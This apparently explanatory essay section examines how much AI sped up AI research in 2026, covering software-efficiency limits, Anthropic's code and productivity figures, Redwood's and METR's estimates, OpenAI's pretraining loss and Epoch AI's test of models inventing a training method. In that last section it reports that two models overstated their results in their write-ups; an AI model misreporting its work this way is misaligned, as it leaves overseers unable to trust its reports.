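Forethought estimated the limit on software efficiency by comparing AI with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations over a lifetime of learning. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 calculations to train, software could improve about 10,000-fold before AI learned as efficiently as a person. Forethought estimates that this gap is between 100-fold and 1,000,000-fold.

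Forethought then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on human learning. The largest gain could come from more data. The brain has about 10^14 connections but, by its rough count, takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. If the brain followed the same scaling laws as language models, a smaller network trained on more data could match it with far less computation. AI could also learn from better teaching material, and its algorithms would not have to work within a biological brain.

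Some of these gains may overlap, and the total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude is much larger than anything developers have achieved. Even the lower end is a millionfold improvement, while the compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold since 2019.

Progress could slow well before software reaches its overall limit. If AI can improve only those parts of training that use half the compute, Amdahl's law limits the total gain to twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to test and the rest then limits further progress.

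Burtsev adds that the limit may apply only to one approach to AI. Feedback weakens as an approach nears its limit, but a new architecture or training method could move the limit and start another period of acceleration. Forethought's model leaves out such changes. Within the current approach, making 30 years of progress in one year would require software to improve by about 30 orders of magnitude, nearly twice as many as in Forethought's highest estimate of what is possible.

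## Speed-ups measured inside AI companies in 2026

In 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published the first detailed figures on how much AI speeds up AI research. Few of these figures separate the effect of labour from that of compute. A company that gives its researchers AI coding agents usually also buys more chips for experiments and trains larger models, and any of the three could speed up progress.

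### Eight times as much code

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the number of lines of code merged into the company's shared codebase per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025, and reached eight times its earlier level in the second quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code. The line count measures labour, since the AI systems that write code take the place of people, but it covers code and not research.

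Kwa argued in July that researchers at Anthropic must nevertheless be more than twice as productive as before. The argument uses a production function for a single researcher, whose inputs are code and everything else: thinking, reading results, talking to colleagues. Suppose researchers spent a share h of their time on coding before AI, code output has since risen by a factor M, and the other work goes no faster. If the two inputs combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, the researcher's output rises by a factor

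U = M^h

With M = 8 and a share h of 0.5, U is 2.8. This value of h is roughly the median of what people told Kwa they found reasonable. U depends heavily on h, and would be 1.9 at h = 0.3 and 4.3 at h = 0.7.

The choice of function matters much less. In a CES function, if AI multiplies the code written per hour by p, and researchers divide their time in the best way, then

U = (h · p^(σ − 1) + 1 − h)^(1/(σ − 1)) and M = p^σ · U^(1 − σ)

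Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work, not between labour and compute. Since M is known to be 8, each value of σ implies a value for everything else:

| σ | Increase in code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Increase in researcher output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114-fold | 3.5% | 2.56-fold |
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
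| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |
| 3 | 4.2-fold | 95% | 3.07-fold |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers who can code faster spend less time coding, so code output can rise eightfold only if coding has become far more than eight times as fast. If they are substitutes, researchers spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up can produce the same increase in output. The two effects almost cancel only because 8 happens to be close to e², or 7.4.

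Coding and other research work cannot be strict complements (σ = 0) here. If they were, researchers could at most double their other work by giving up coding time, and code would double with it. Kwa thinks Anthropic's researchers still spend more than 17% of their time coding, which would put σ above 0.5. Kwa's February forecast deliberately allows no substitution between tasks, an assumption that was too strict if the new code is as useful as the old.

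### Whether the new code is worth as much

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. One reason is that AI probably helps most with the least important code. Kwa tried a version of the calculation in which the speed-up for important code is only the cube root of the speed-up for unimportant code. If researchers used to split their coding time equally between the two, this version implies that AI has made unimportant coding 23 times as fast and important coding 2.8 times as fast, and that researcher output has risen 2.5-fold. Other plausible splits give increases of 2.3-fold to 2.7-fold.

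AI also writes longer code. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers added about 1.8 times as many lines (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.6) on tasks where they could use AI. Dividing by 1.8 leaves 4.4 times as much code and lowers the estimate to about 2. Kwa doubts that length explains more than a factor of two, because lines per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in early 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

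AI also writes code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, such as code for a diagram of all the dependencies in a project. Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, objected that if code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times, "and then the argument falls apart". Under Kwa's first formula, that would make researchers only 1.6 times as productive.

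A reader of the note questioned a more basic assumption, that researchers divide their time sensibly. Kwa relies on it to infer that code must be valuable because researchers produce so much of it. One could equally assume that code is a poor substitute for other research work, and infer that they produce too much. The reader also suspected that much of the new code goes into products like Claude Code, which may make business sense but isn't AI research.

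Kwa's central estimate was 2.5-fold. Randomised trials would be better evidence, since they compare the same kind of work with and without AI, with everything else unchanged. In the early 2025 trial, AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. METR (2026) found that developers from that trial who took part again later in the year needed 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but neither result clearly differs from zero. The true effect may be much larger, because the developers and tasks that gain most from AI tend to drop out of such a trial. None of these developers was doing AI research at a frontier company.

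### From faster researchers to faster AI progress

Even a reliable figure for researchers' productivity would not give the speed of research, because research also needs compute. In Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that the Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, converts that answer into a speed of research. It takes the answer to mean that AI is as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, which is a fourfold increase in serial labour.

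Redwood assumes that research output is proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45, so four times the labour makes research 2.15 times as fast. But research accounts for only about two thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster employees do not speed up. Overall, AI progress becomes 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a 5.3-fold increase in serial labour.

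Redwood also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give speed-ups of 1.3 and 2.1. It thinks the fourfold figure is very unlikely to be right in this sense. Its own low-confidence guess is 1.55, which by the same calculation makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast.

This estimate completely separates labour from compute only because Redwood assumed a function that does so. The exponents are judgements rather than measurements. Redwood expects the formula to hold for increases of less than about 30-fold but says reality might be quite different after several orders of magnitude, especially if the true function is closer to CES.

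Kwa used the same exponents to show that a measure of labour leaves out the contribution of compute. If compute grew eightfold over two years while serial labour rose 3.5-fold, research would be 5.1 times as fast. Labour would account for a factor of 2 and compute for a factor of 2.5.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on models, training compute and staffing. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

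The published part relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Models may also have improved faster on tasks that a program can grade than on messier work.

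METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) write that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the cause. That leaves experiment compute, the input that matters in the production function, as a possible cause.

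Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this objection. If AI makes researchers more productive, each chip they use for experiments becomes more valuable, so a company has good reason to buy more of them. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. For example, with Redwood's exponents, research becomes twice as fast if labour and research compute both rise to twice their earlier trend, but only 1.46 times as fast if labour alone does.

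The estimates of researcher productivity support the same conclusion. If two thirds of progress comes from research and the rest from training compute, which grows no faster than before, research must go 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace. Kwa's 2.5-fold increase in labour would make research only 1.7 times as fast. Research compute at 2.5 times its earlier trend would make up the difference. AI help with work other than coding would also do so, as would improvements that were easier to find.

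Some of the acceleration may not come from research inputs. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of online posts that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on the same kind of index also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak then to be the cause. Anthropic's doubling might be the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later. Epoch AI found the earlier acceleration on three of four measures. The exception was a test in which models have no outside tools and five attempts to submit working code.

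dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's data and found that they also fit a single jump when Anthropic moved to the larger Mythos models, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump would be mainly an effect of model size, and only the steeper slope after it could reflect faster research.

The distinction between AI and compute matters for Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the policy has a threshold for progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that the cause is plausibly AI and not extra compute or other inputs. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On 10 November, the company said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future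 models.

### What the doubling implies about complementarity

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour has already made progress about twice as fast without compute becoming a bottleneck. Davidson concludes that this rules out production functions with the strongest complementarity that economists have proposed. For example, with equal weights and ρ = −1, even unlimited labour could only double the speed of research. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson has always thought more plausible.

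The argument works only if research compute stayed on its earlier path. If labour and compute both double, any CES function with constant returns gives twice as much research, whatever the value of ρ. So if Tadepalli is right that research compute rose along with AI labour, the doubling is compatible even with ρ = −1. METR found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic can buy more chips in that time, so the finding does not show what would happen if it couldn't.

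### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November, OpenAI published a record of its models' loss at the end of pretraining, the first stage of training. Loss measures a model's error in predicting text, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results for models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

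Standard scaling laws would predict a slowdown. They have the form

loss = floor + B · (C · S)^(−a)

where C · S is effective compute and B and a are positive constants. If effective compute grows by the same factor every year, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks by the same percentage every year, so each year's fall is smaller than the last. Suppose a is 0.05 and effective compute grows tenfold a year. The reducible loss then shrinks by 11% a year, and after five years the annual fall is little more than half what it was at first.

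The loss can fall seven times as fast under such a law only if the logarithm of effective compute grows more than seven times as fast. A company that had been tripling its effective compute every year would have to increase it more than 2,000-fold a year. It seems more likely that OpenAI's methods changed the law's constants, or that several years of gains came at once.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives an explanation of the second kind. By this account OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of ordinary human research and a stock of underused compute within a few months. gw does not claim that this is definitely true, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. It needs no help from AI researchers, and it implies that the loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

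We can't tell from the loss record which of these explanations is right. A model can predict better because its developers trained it on more chips or because people or AI systems improved its algorithms. The record also omits much of what developers do. Kaplan (2026) published a similar curve for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

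### Asking AI to invent a training method

Epoch AI ran a more direct test, described in October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. Epoch asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the human method and still did not fully solve the task.

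Anthropic had reported a much better result in April. Its agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a known performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97% using 800 combined hours of work and $18,000 of compute. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

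The difference may come partly from what the agents were compared with. Anthropic's agents competed with two people who had a week, while Epoch AI's had to match a method that had already succeeded, and a field produces many failures for each such method. The results also suggest that AI is better at searching for a high score than at finding a new idea. Anthropic's test of research judgement is consistent with this. Mythos Preview suggested a better next step than the researcher's 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but models did so only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

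Of these measurements, Epoch AI's is the most relevant to Lifland's objection, because the models had money for experiments but apparently lacked the ideas to use it well. But a few thousand dollars is far from unlimited compute, and the published result does not show how the models would have performed with a hundred times as much.

### How far this is from the disputed range

The theoretical dispute is about speed-ups of 100- to 1,000-fold or more, whereas the overall speed-ups reported in 2026 range from about 1.1- to 3-fold. The table shows how much extra labour is needed to reach a given speed of research if research compute stays constant and labour and compute have equal weights. The same numbers apply to extra compute if labour stays constant.

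| Speed of research | ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | ρ = −0.155 | ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| 3 times | 9 | 11 | 22 |
| 5 times | 25 | 43 | 1,700 |
| 10 times | 100 | 370 | impossible |
| 50 times | 2,500 | 5.3 million | impossible |
| 100 times | 10,000 | impossible | impossible |

No observation lies in the range where Cobb-Douglas and the AI Futures Model's function clearly differ. Distinguishing them at a twofold speed-up would require telling a 4-fold increase in labour from a 4.4-fold one, but estimates for Anthropic's researchers range from 1.55 to 4. A tenfold speed-up with no extra research compute would help distinguish them, but nobody has reported one.

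Anthropic has published a much larger number, from a test in which it gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The test measures the speed-up of one program, not of research as a whole, and Anthropic warns that the result depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was.

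Commercial incentives may keep the data from showing which of these functions is correct. If companies respond to cheaper AI labour by buying more research compute, as Tadepalli expects, both inputs will grow together, and their ratio will stay close to the one at which all the functions give the same result.
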